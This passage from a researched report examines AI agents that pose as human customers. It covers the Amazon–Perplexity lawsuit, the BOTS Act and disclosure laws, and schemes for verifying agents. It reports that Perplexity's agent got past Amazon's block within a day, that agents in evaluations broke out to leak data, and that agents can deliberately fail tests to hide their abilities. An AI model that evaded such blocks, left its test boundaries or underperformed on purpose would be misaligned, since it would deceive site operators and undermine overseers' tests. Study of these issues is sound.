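| Ticket brokers sued in 2021 | Yes | Yes | Helped, by making speed possible |
| Key and Elite | Not alleged | Yes | No, if people did the buying |
| Visa appointments | Yes | Yes | Helped, by making speed possible |
| Music royalties | No | Yes | Essential to the profit |
| Student aid | No | Yes | The student had to seem real |
| Anthropic's allegation | No | Yes | No |

Extra identities matter in every case in the table. Elite is the clearest example, because a perfect CAPTCHA would have admitted each of its hired buyers. The same is true of Key if its defence is true. A seller that got better at detecting machines but not at counting its customers would push such brokers towards hiring people, which would raise their costs but might not stop them.

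Speed helps only where the allocation rule rewards it, and Smith's scripts played songs no faster than a person could. He needed automation because listening pays so little. At his estimate of half a cent per play, a person playing one song at a time at the scripts' rate would have earned him about 13 cents an hour. That wouldn't cover even a very low wage, so his scheme depended on machines that could pass as listeners. One person tending many devices would have earned him more per hour, but that is also automation.

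Even in the music case, the plays would not have been legitimate if humans had made them. One of Smith's distributors banned artificial plays created "by human or non-human means". A person paid to leave a muted phone playing all night would break that rule. A blind subscriber would presumably comply with it even if her AI agent chose and started her music. The pool is meant to reward music that somebody wants to hear, and whether a human started the music is only a rough guide to that.

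The student aid cases are similar. A college has no reason to refuse money to a real student who has an agent fill in her application, because she still intends to study. The problem is applications for invented students, who have no such intention, whether a person or an agent fills in the form.

### Cases that nobody detects

The reported cases include only operators that somebody noticed, and these are not typical, because large operations are easier to find. Suppose each false account has a one in a thousand chance of being exposed, independently of the others, and one exposed account leads investigators to the rest. An operation with 1,040 accounts, the number in Smith's email, then has a 65% chance of discovery, while an operation with ten accounts has a 1% chance. Under these assumptions, a hundred operators with ten accounts each could together run nearly as many accounts as Smith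 did, and investigators would on average find only one of them.

Reported cases also overrepresent careless operators. According to the FTC, Elite's owners boasted about their business and their circumvention software in a television documentary in April 2025. AISI discovered its own incident when general security monitoring, not monitoring of the agents, flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

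Victims seldom know enough to complain. A fan who finds a concert sold out cannot tell whether resellers or other fans bought the tickets, and an applicant who finds no free appointments cannot tell who took them. Regulators have to choose which of the operators they know about to pursue, and they are likely to prefer those who made large profits and left good records, such as Smith's emails.

The court record also lags years behind the technology. Smith began in 2017, distributors suspected him in 2018, prosecutors charged him in 2024, and the judge sentenced him in 2026. Elite's Metallica purchases ended in March 2025, when the best agent in Open CaptchaWorld could solve only about 40% of the puzzles. So the absence of language models from these court files is weak evidence about what agents were doing by late 2026. If operators had started using language models to pose as customers in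 the summer of 2026, the first judgments might not appear for several years.

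## Court rulings and laws on agents that do not declare themselves

Disputes between companies can reach a judge sooner than fraud cases. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shopped in customers' own accounts at their request but did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon's complaint did not involve scarce goods or extra identities. Within nine months, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had ruled on an early stage of the case. According to The Indian Express, no federal appeals court had previously considered whether AI agents may use websites on their users' behalf.

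### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", in an opinion excerpted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Only the user's browser exchanges messages with Amazon. PPC Land reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity sent no direct requests.

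Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes Amazon's claim that Perplexity designed Comet "to falsely portray its activities as coming from Google Chrome". Comet resembles Chrome partly because both are built on the same open-source code, so Perplexity's refusal to add a label is better evidence of its intent than the resemblance is.

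Amazon's account of August 2025 is more damaging, if true. On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of private customer accounts. Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's description of the complaint. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. In a formal letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading Amazon's identification of the Comet AI agent", and it sued four days later.

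### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that, in her view, the Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

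According to Jones Day (2026), Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. She relied on the Ninth Circuit's earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. That court held that Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had given permission.

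The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban just before it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and a three-judge panel vacated the ban on 4 August.

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

The part of the CFAA that Amazon invoked applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. The panel followed the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* and took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. According to National Law Review, the judges reasoned that the user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions. On the evidence before the panel, that was not enough to show that Perplexity had entered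 Amazon's servers.

According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon had argued that the agent does the sending and receiving, and that it exists on Perplexity's system even when it works through a user's computer. The parties disagree about whether the browser that clicks or the model that chooses the click enters Amazon's site.

According to the opinion, the user was the one who accessed Amazon, because "whoever" in the statute means a person or an organisation. The assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), who quotes the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the earlier injunction ruling "shockingly poor".

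The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an assistant to shop.

California's statute also covers anyone who causes unauthorised access, which might seem to fit Perplexity better. The panel said that it was still the user who accessed the computers or caused the access. This is arguably the weakest step in its reasoning, since a company whose servers choose each click could be said to cause the access together with the user.

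The result depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. National Law Review suggests that a case could look very different if the developer's own servers contacted the website, if the agent acted without a specific instruction, or if the developer controlled the login credentials. Agents in customers' own browsers are the hardest for websites to recognise, and under this ruling they are also legally safer for their developers.

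### What the ruling leaves undecided

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The panel did not decide whether concealing an agent is wrongful in itself, because the hacking claim failed once the judges concluded that the user was the one entering. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that concealment could not have made the claim succeed anyway. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is a contract term, and the commentary interprets *Van Buren* as holding that breaching such a term does not violate the CFAA. That interpretation goes further than the Supreme Court did, because a footnote in *Van Buren* left open whether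 contractual limits on access can count under the statute.

The IAPP commentary points out that Amazon's conditions on agents address the users who deploy them, not developers such as Perplexity. The customer may therefore be the one in breach of contract. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's post and added comments to it, asks whether Amazon could now sue its own users. He worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they do not check what every site permits, but he sees why the law might support a site that has clearly said it does not want agents.

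Goldman also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the unclear facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for getting scarce seats and helped them avoid blocks by relaying their requests through many network addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. If only the user of a tool ever counts as acting, Ticketmaster should perhaps have pursued only the brokers. Courts could reconcile the two cases by asking how much a supplier helps its users, but Goldman notes that nobody has defined how much help is too much.

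### The case after August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September and left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, relying on contract law in its amended complaint of 21 September. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon means that those servers sometimes contacted Amazon's directly, the August reasoning would not cover those visits.

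At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would be consistent with the appeal ruling, because an employee who tries out the assistant on Amazon is a user acting for Perplexity. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had cut some of the amended suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity is liable.

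### Control of the site or choice of tool

Amazon's main argument is about security. In its October letter, Amazon said that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. An agent that hides that it is an agent also makes the risk harder for Amazon to manage. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon said that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

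The panel was not persuaded that Amazon needed the protection of an injunction. Bristows, a law firm, notes that the judges called the cyber-risk argument "weak" because Amazon had offered little evidence for it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the hearing, and Bristows wonders whether the judges would have taken the same view after that break-in. But those agents were taking part in a hacking evaluation, so the incident is little evidence of the risks of an assistant that shops for a customer.

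Perplexity argues that people may choose which software they use to access their own accounts. It also says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon may care about both advertising and security, and its interest in advertising does not make its security argument false. The panel gave weight to users' interests, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

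Outside groups were similarly divided. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law and welcomed the result as a victory for users and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. A broad anti-hacking law could also threaten researchers whose software collects data from a site against its owner's wishes.

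These arguments allow a compromise in which users choose their agents and the agents identify themselves. Amazon says it requires this, but it may still refuse an agent that complies. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found that on 22 September Amazon's robots.txt file disallowed 99 named programs, including Google's shopping agent, from the entire site. Meta's documentation gives no user-agent string for Muse, so Amazon could not list it in the file.

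Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions customers had agreed to. Amazon could therefore stop at least some visits by an undeclared agent without winning a lawsuit. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that can decide whether to work with a delivery app. The comparison fits an app presented as a partner better than it fits a tool that a customer uses in her own account.

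### The BOTS Act and one concert ticket

The Amazon dispute concerns general access to a store, but a more specific US law, the BOTS Act of 2016, applies to the fan's concert ticket. It makes it illegal to "circumvent" a technical control, such as a security check, if the ticket seller uses that control to enforce its published ticket limits or to protect its published rules on who buys first, such as the rules of a queue.

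If the fan's agent buys one ticket through her account, waits its turn, and never encounters a check for automation, it has not circumvented anything, even though it has not declared itself. The Act does not require anyone to disclose that software made a purchase.

The answer is less clear if the agent solves a CAPTCHA to enter the queue. The seller could argue that the CAPTCHA protects the order of the queue from software and that the agent got around it. The fan could reply that her agent answered the challenge as presented and took no one else's turn. The Act does not define "circumvent", so a court would have to decide what the word means here and what the seller used the CAPTCHA for. If the CAPTCHA served only to keep out automation, and not to enforce a ticket limit or an order rule, the ban would not cover it.

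The case against the fan is much stronger if the agent opens a second account to exceed a posted limit. Whether she or the agent filled in the form would make little difference, since the FTC has also used the Act against brokers who allegedly hired people to do the clicking.

The Act covers only public events at venues with a capacity above 200, so it does not protect visa appointments or free computing. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it, and people further back in the queue have no right to sue under it.

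### Disclosure laws assume a human audience

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot "to communicate or interact with another person in California online" with intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must also be to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Disclosing that the bot is a bot removes liability under the law.

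A claim over the fan's agent would probably fail under this law. The agent deals only with software, though a lawyer could argue that it interacts with the ticket seller through that software, since the law's definition of "person" includes companies. Even then, the agent's account may not count as a bot. The law defines a bot as an automated account on which all or substantially all of the actions are not a person's, and the fan may use her account herself most of the time. More importantly, the agent's message is true, since it asks for one ticket for a real customer who intends to pay.

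Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. A natural person is a human being, so companies and their ticketing software do not count. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU's amendments that year postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems but left this date unchanged.

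The fan's agent interacts with one natural person, the fan, who knows what it is. If an employee of the seller joined a support chat with the agent, the employee might also be entitled to know what it is, provided the developer intended the agent to talk to people in this way. The same message could therefore require a disclosure if an employee reads it but not if a program does.

This gap is understandable, because both laws aim to prevent people from being misled about whom they are talking to. In a ticket sale, telling the seller's software about the agent would help others in the queue only if the seller used the information to share out tickets more fairly.

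Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement to a website can be the basis of fraud even if no employee reads it. A representation may count as made when someone submits it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The prosecution must still prove that the defendant was dishonest and intended to gain money or other property or to cause a loss of it. A reseller with 5,000 invented names is easier to charge with fraud than a fan whose agent buys one ticket at the full price.

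### Duties to identify an agent to a website

The BOTS Act, California's bot law and the AI Act do not require agents to identify themselves to websites. In 2026, the clearest such duty comes from websites' own terms. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. National Law Review advises other website owners to consider whether their terms adequately cover how automated agents identify themselves.

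Terms of this kind apply only to people who have agreed to them. They can also differ between sites, so an agent that compares prices at 50 shops may face 50 sets of terms, and its user is unlikely to read any of them. The agent's developer could add the identifying text much more easily than the user could, but it may have no contract with the shops, and it loses business if they use the text to turn its customers away.

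## Tests of ways to establish who or what is asking

A developer could add the identifying text that Amazon's terms require, but any other program could copy it. Website operators therefore need evidence that is harder to copy, and the right kind depends on what they want to know. A signature can link a request to a known agent, while a personhood credential can show that a buyer has not already bought. An operator who only wants less traffic can set a puzzle that costs money for an agent to solve, though this reveals nothing about who sent the agent.

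### Signed agents

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets an automated client sign its requests. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The client signs with a private key. Only the key's holder can make that signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

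Suppose the fan's agent comes from a developer that has adopted the protocol. Its request to the ticket seller then works like this:

1. The developer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. The developer registers the file's address with companies that check signatures for websites. Cloudflare takes registrations through a form and asks developers to sign the file with each key in it, to prove that they hold the keys. Fingerprint runs a separate registration that takes one to two weeks. The protocol itself works without any registration.
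3. When the agent requests the ticket page, it attaches the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the key file. The description includes the times when the signature was created and will expire, and a short code that identifies the key.
4. The seller's software, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters the seller's traffic, fetches the key file or uses a stored copy. It finds the right key and checks the signature and the expiry time.
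5. If the signature is valid, the seller decides what to do with the request. It can admit the agent, limit how often it visits, or turn it away.

A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major point out that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the key file is on a well-known company's domain, the domain is good evidence of who the operator is. For less familiar domains, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which an operator gives its own identity, the agent's purpose and the expected request rate. Operators write these cards themselves, so a site still has to trust the operator or whoever maintains the registry. A site can use several registries at once, according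 to PPC Land's *cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

The signature also contains no information about the people an agent serves. A developer with a million customers can sign all their requests with the same key. If a seller receives six signed requests for six tickets, it cannot tell from the signatures whether they come from six fans or one reseller.

A request without a Web Bot Auth signature could come from a person or a disguised agent, because neither people's browsers nor disguised agents sign their requests. Cloudflare's sample signed request has the user-agent string of an ordinary copy of Chrome on Windows, which would suggest a person if the signature were missing. Web Bot Auth can stop bots from impersonating signed agents and keep honest agents from being wrongly rejected, but it doesn't help a verifier judge unsigned visitors.

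Someone who obtains a copy of a signed request may be able to misuse it. The protocol allows a signature to cover only the name of the site, and such a signature is valid for any page or action there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three hours, longer than many ticket sales. They also recommend signing the page and the type of request, and adding a random number that the site can refuse to accept twice, but a signature without these is still valid under the draft.

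An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and publish new keys at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A new address is another easily obtained pseudonym of the kind Friedman and Resnick studied, so sites have reason to be cautious with unfamiliar signed agents.

Adoption of request signing is growing from a very low base. At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined signed its requests. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, part of a software vendor's documentation, reports that OpenAI now signs its agent traffic and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check the signatures. The protocol became an official working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP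 Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Lumar calls it "still niche on the open web". These examples do not show what share of agents' requests are signed.

More agents will sign if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. However good the cryptography is, developers have a reason not to sign if they expect sites to block recognised agents, as Cloudflare probably did with Manus.

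### Personhood credentials

A ticket seller mainly needs to know whether the person behind a request has already bought a ticket. A personhood credential can establish this without revealing the buyer's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody must be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

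The issuer has to check that each applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. A government could use its existing identity records. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses a device called the Orb to photograph the applicant's irises. It converts their pattern into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled.

The fan could then use her credential in a ticket sale as follows:

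1. When she enrols, her phone creates a secret number *s*. It gives the issuer a scrambled version from which nobody can recover *s*, and the issuer adds this version to a list of enrolled people.
2. When the sale opens, the seller sends an identifier *v* for that sale. Her phone calculates the pseudonym *N* = *H*(*s*, *v*). The function *H* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from *N* to *s*.
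3. Her phone sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The claim here is that *N* comes from the secret of somebody on the list.
4. The seller checks the proof and looks for *N* among the pseudonyms that have already bought a ticket in this sale.

If the fan tries to buy again, her phone produces the same *N* and the seller refuses. At the next concert, *v* is different, so *N* is too, and the seller cannot connect the two purchases through the credential. World's system works broadly this way.

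When an issuer compares each applicant with everyone enrolled, the share of applicants wrongly rejected as duplicates rises as the list grows. If two different people's codes match with probability *f*, an applicant who joins *n* others will be wrongly rejected with probability of about *nf*. World reported about 12 million verified people in May 2025. At that size, keeping wrongful rejections below 1% requires *f* to be less than about one in 1.2 billion. A large biometric issuer therefore needs a feature as distinctive as the iris.

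World's growth shows that an issuer can enrol millions of people in many countries, but not how many people hold two credentials or how many credentials are used by someone other than the person who enrolled. A ticket seller would need both numbers to know how far to trust the limit.

### Delegating a credential to an agent

Software can carry out every step of using a personhood credential after enrolment, so the credential does not show that a human is at the browser. That suits the fan, who wants her agent to buy the ticket. She could sign a statement that lets the agent, identified by its key, buy one ticket in this sale for at most 80 euros before midnight. The agent would present the statement with the proof from her credential. The seller would then have the message that was missing from the signalling game, that the buyer is a machine acting for one real person who has not yet bought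 a ticket.

Giving the agent the secret number itself would be riskier, because the agent could then use her claim in every sale, and so could anyone who took over the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to delegate authority to agents by extending the standards websites already use for logins. A token links the agent to its user and lists what the agent may do. Such tokens normally involve an account with a known provider, so they make the responsible person easier to find than a personhood credential does, but give that person less privacy.

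### Privacy, exclusion and sale

Critics of biometric credentials object that people cannot replace their irises if the data leaks. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data, and in May Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning. World replies that it deletes the images by default and splits each iris code among several parties so that none holds the whole code.

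The cryptography addresses the worry about a central store of codes better than the worry about what sites will do, because it hides only the information that passes through it. A ticket seller could ask for the credential and also for a name, an email address and a payment card, and the buyer would gain no privacy. If credentials became common, sites that now admit anonymous visitors might start to require them.

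Any credential also excludes people who cannot or will not get it. They may live far from an issuer, lack a suitable phone or documents, or refuse a scan. Sites can reduce this problem by accepting several issuers, but a person who enrols with four can then make four claims. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but that would weaken the privacy the system is meant to provide. A seller must either exclude some people or let others claim more than once, though a limit of four claims per person is still far better than no limit.

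The most important objection for scarce goods is that people can sell or lend their credentials. In May 2023, TechCrunch reported that buyers in China were paying $30 or less for World credentials obtained in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. In the lottery from the theory section, if the operator pays 30 euros for each credential and uses it once, it profits most by buying about 770, and an ordinary entrant's chance of a ticket falls only from 20% to 17%. But if each credential works in ten sales, the cost per sale is 3 euros, the most profitable number rises to about 13,300, and the entrant's chance falls to 5.5%.

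A site can make lending harder by requiring a fresh face scan that matches the person who enrolled. The lender then has to be available for every sale and will presumably want payment each time. Honest users have to be available too, which removes much of the benefit of sending an agent. A compromise would be to require the scan only when the fan authorises her agent, perhaps the day before the sale. She then wouldn't need to be available during the sale, but a paid lender could also authorise a reseller's agent in advance.

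Paying people to enrol may increase the supply of credentials for sale, because it attracts people who need the money. Brazil's data protection authority banned World from paying for iris scans in January 2025. The authority questioned whether people who are paid can consent freely, but the ban may also discourage people from enrolling only to sell the credential.

### Reasoning gates

Some sites' problem is the number of requests, so they do not need to know who is asking. Kumar and colleagues propose requiring computing effort from agents through "reasoning gates", which are text puzzles that a language model can solve only by producing a lot of text.

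Each puzzle gives one clue for each letter of a hidden word, and the first letters of the answers spell the word. In an easy example, the clues are an ancient epic about the siege of Troy, the layering of social classes, a straight unbroken path, a research method in which anthropologists immerse themselves, and the study of human society. The answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which give "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues from more varied fields. A site sends a client several puzzles and admits the client if it solves enough of them.

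Kumar and colleagues chose this format after ruling out others. Programming tasks would force the site to run strangers' code to mark it. Specialised software easily solves ordinary logic puzzles, and trivia is easy to look up. An attacker with powerful chips or a network of hijacked computers could easily complete proof-of-work puzzles, which require a long calculation.

The researchers measured cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that developers usually pay for. The largest gap came with the hardest puzzles, where OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to generate the material and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000, or 9.2 times as many, to reach a correct response. The ratio averaged 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for other models.

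Whether this is enough depends on what the client wants. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, 46,000 tokens cost 46 cents. That would hardly deter a reseller who hopes to make 200 euros on a ticket, but a scraper that had to pay it for each of ten million pages would owe 4.6 million dollars.

The ratio also holds only if the client tries to solve the puzzle. At the same price, generating a puzzle costs the site about 5 cents. If the site never reused puzzles, an attacker could cost the site about 49,000 dollars by requesting a million puzzles and ignoring them all. Reusing puzzles avoids that expense but lets attackers save the answers. The researchers acknowledge that generation currently costs more than they would like.

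They also tested the gates on ten volunteers and on AI agents. Some agents used a website through the Browser Use framework, and others connected directly to a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside tools.

| Who attempted the gate | Passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
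| Browser agent using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| Browser agent using o3 | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| MCP agent using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| MCP agent using o3 | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

Kumar and colleagues see the human results as partly good news, because they suggest that operators could not cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles. But a public website could not give such puzzles to its ordinary visitors, so the researchers propose letting people skip them by proving they are human in another way, such as logging in. The fan's agent, working in her signed-in browser, could then skip them too. The puzzles would mostly burden agents that have no person's account to use, which may be acceptable if the site's main problem is scraping.

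Agents that run on small models may have more trouble than the table suggests. On mixed puzzles, o3 was right 61% of the time, GPT-4o 37% and the small open model Gemma 3-4b only 4%. A site can use easier puzzles to admit weaker agents, but those puzzles also cost stronger agents less to solve. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might need far fewer tokens or reason for longer.

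If a client has to spend 46 cents either way, a simple fee gives that money to the site, whereas a puzzle spends it on electricity and computing time that benefit nobody. Kumar and colleagues recognise the environmental impact and suggest that future gates could require useful work instead. The puzzle's main advantage is that the client needs no payment account with the site.

### Proof-of-Agentness

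Some site operators want visits from agents but not from scripts, which can flood a site with junk at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) tests two ways to establish whether a language model is taking part in an interaction: a challenge that the client has to answer and a classifier that analyzes the client's behavior.

The challenge is a long report followed by a question. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report contains measurements of several substances scattered among irrelevant figures, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher value. The site's software builds such reports by filling templates with randomly chosen names and numbers, so the answer is known in advance. Creating a challenge and checking the reply takes about a third of a millisecond and is far less work than generating a reasoning gate.

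Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%, using an average of 1,647 tokens per question. Individual models scored between 85% and 100%, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two of the errors by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 came from a safety filter that blocked questions about food safety. Xu and Li also wrote two simple scripts, which scored 21% and 4% on the same questions.

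A 21% success rate is high for a script that needs three milliseconds per question. If a site allows retries, the script will pass after about five tries on average. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its success rate to about 1%, if the answers are independent. The average model would still pass 90% of the time, but the weakest would pass only 61%. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple scripts can answer, which would avoid lowering the models' pass rates.

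Someone could also write a better script. The researchers' collection has only 40 templates and 291 questions, and they warn that a person who learns the templates could answer with fixed rules. The site therefore has to keep the collection secret and replace it from time to time.

A client can also use a language model to pass the challenge and then send everything else by script. The 1,647 tokens used on the challenge come to about a sixth of a token per request over 10,000 requests. The site can repeat the challenge more often, but honest agents then use more tokens too.

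For the behavioural test, Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shop where people, scripted bots and AI agents chose products such as wireless mice. Some of the bots imitated people by sending real mouse and keyboard events, and others used the same tools as AI agents. Four types of classifier sorted the visits into the three groups with accuracies from 92.2% to 100%, averaging 95.8%.

Those figures come from 600 test visits. Only 24 were human, made by four of the study's twelve participants. The classifiers recognised all 24 and never mistook a bot or an agent for a person. Even if the 24 visits were independent, a result without errors is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 12%. All the mistakes confused bots with agents. Two classifiers erred only on the task of choosing mice, where they labelled nearly 40% of the bots' visits as agents.

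The automated clients in the test data were also the same programs as in the training data, working on a different shopping task. All three agents ran on models from one family. The study therefore shows that the classifiers can recognise familiar programs doing a new task, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar agent built to look human. Xu and Li call for a larger study.

They suggest combining the evidence into an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100. A client gets 100 if it passes the challenge or has a verified declaration, such as a valid Web Bot Auth signature. The second rule is hard to reconcile with their own argument that a script can use an agent's credentials. A site that wants proof that a language model is taking part should probably challenge signed clients too.

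### Why a test for agents does not identify people

There are no results from people taking the Proof-of-Agentness challenge, but a patient person could presumably read the report and answer. Xu and Li had earlier worked on a stricter test, described in *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to keep out people as well as scripts. It is intended for services such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a person might pose as an agent.

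The aCAPTCHA test has three rounds. In each, the client fetches a technical text, answers a question about it and submits the answer within 15 seconds. The later texts refer back to the earlier ones, so the client has to remember them. In theory, a script fails because it cannot understand the text, a language model without tools fails because it cannot send the answer, and a person fails because reading takes too long.

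The researchers tested one agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions. Its median time per round was 7.1 seconds, and it stayed within the time limit in 18 sessions, or 90%. The 90% figure does not account for wrong answers, which ended some sessions early. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the researchers recorded 47. A session that ended early lost at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions must have ended early. The agent therefore passed at most 13 of the 20 sessions, or 65%.

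Xu and colleagues estimated human times from published reading and typing speeds rather than testing people. They calculated that a text of average length would take a person at least 148 seconds per round. The estimate is probably good enough to show that hardly anyone could read and answer in 15 seconds. But the researchers accept that they cannot exclude a person who has an agent pass the test and then takes over the account.

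Failing such a test does not reliably show that a client is human, because an agent can fail on purpose by answering wrongly or waiting too long. Suppose half of a site's clients are people, who always fail, and half are agents, which pass 65% of the time when they try. A client that fails is then human with a probability of about 74%. If every agent fails on purpose, that probability falls to 50%, the same as before the test.

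An agent can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one it lacks. Passing is therefore some evidence that an agent took part, but failing is poor evidence that none did. Westwood's survey respondent already hid its abilities this way. Scripts and weaker agents would also fail without trying to, so even a site with no disguised agents could not assume that clients that failed were people.

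### Choosing by need

Only personhood credentials are designed to count people, which a service must do to give each person one share. They are most useful where the recipient never appears in person, as with a free computing trial or a paid survey. At a concert or a consulate, a lottery with a name check at the door can enforce the limit without a new credential. Signatures cannot enforce it because one key may be used for any number of people. Reasoning gates cannot either, because anyone willing to pay for the tokens can make additional claims.

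A site can limit load without counting people. It can cap the request rate of each signed agent and charge unsigned clients a fee or send them through a gate. Honest agents then have a reason to sign, provided the cap is high enough. Proof-of-Agentness suits a narrower case, where the operator of a service built for agents wants to keep out simple scripts.

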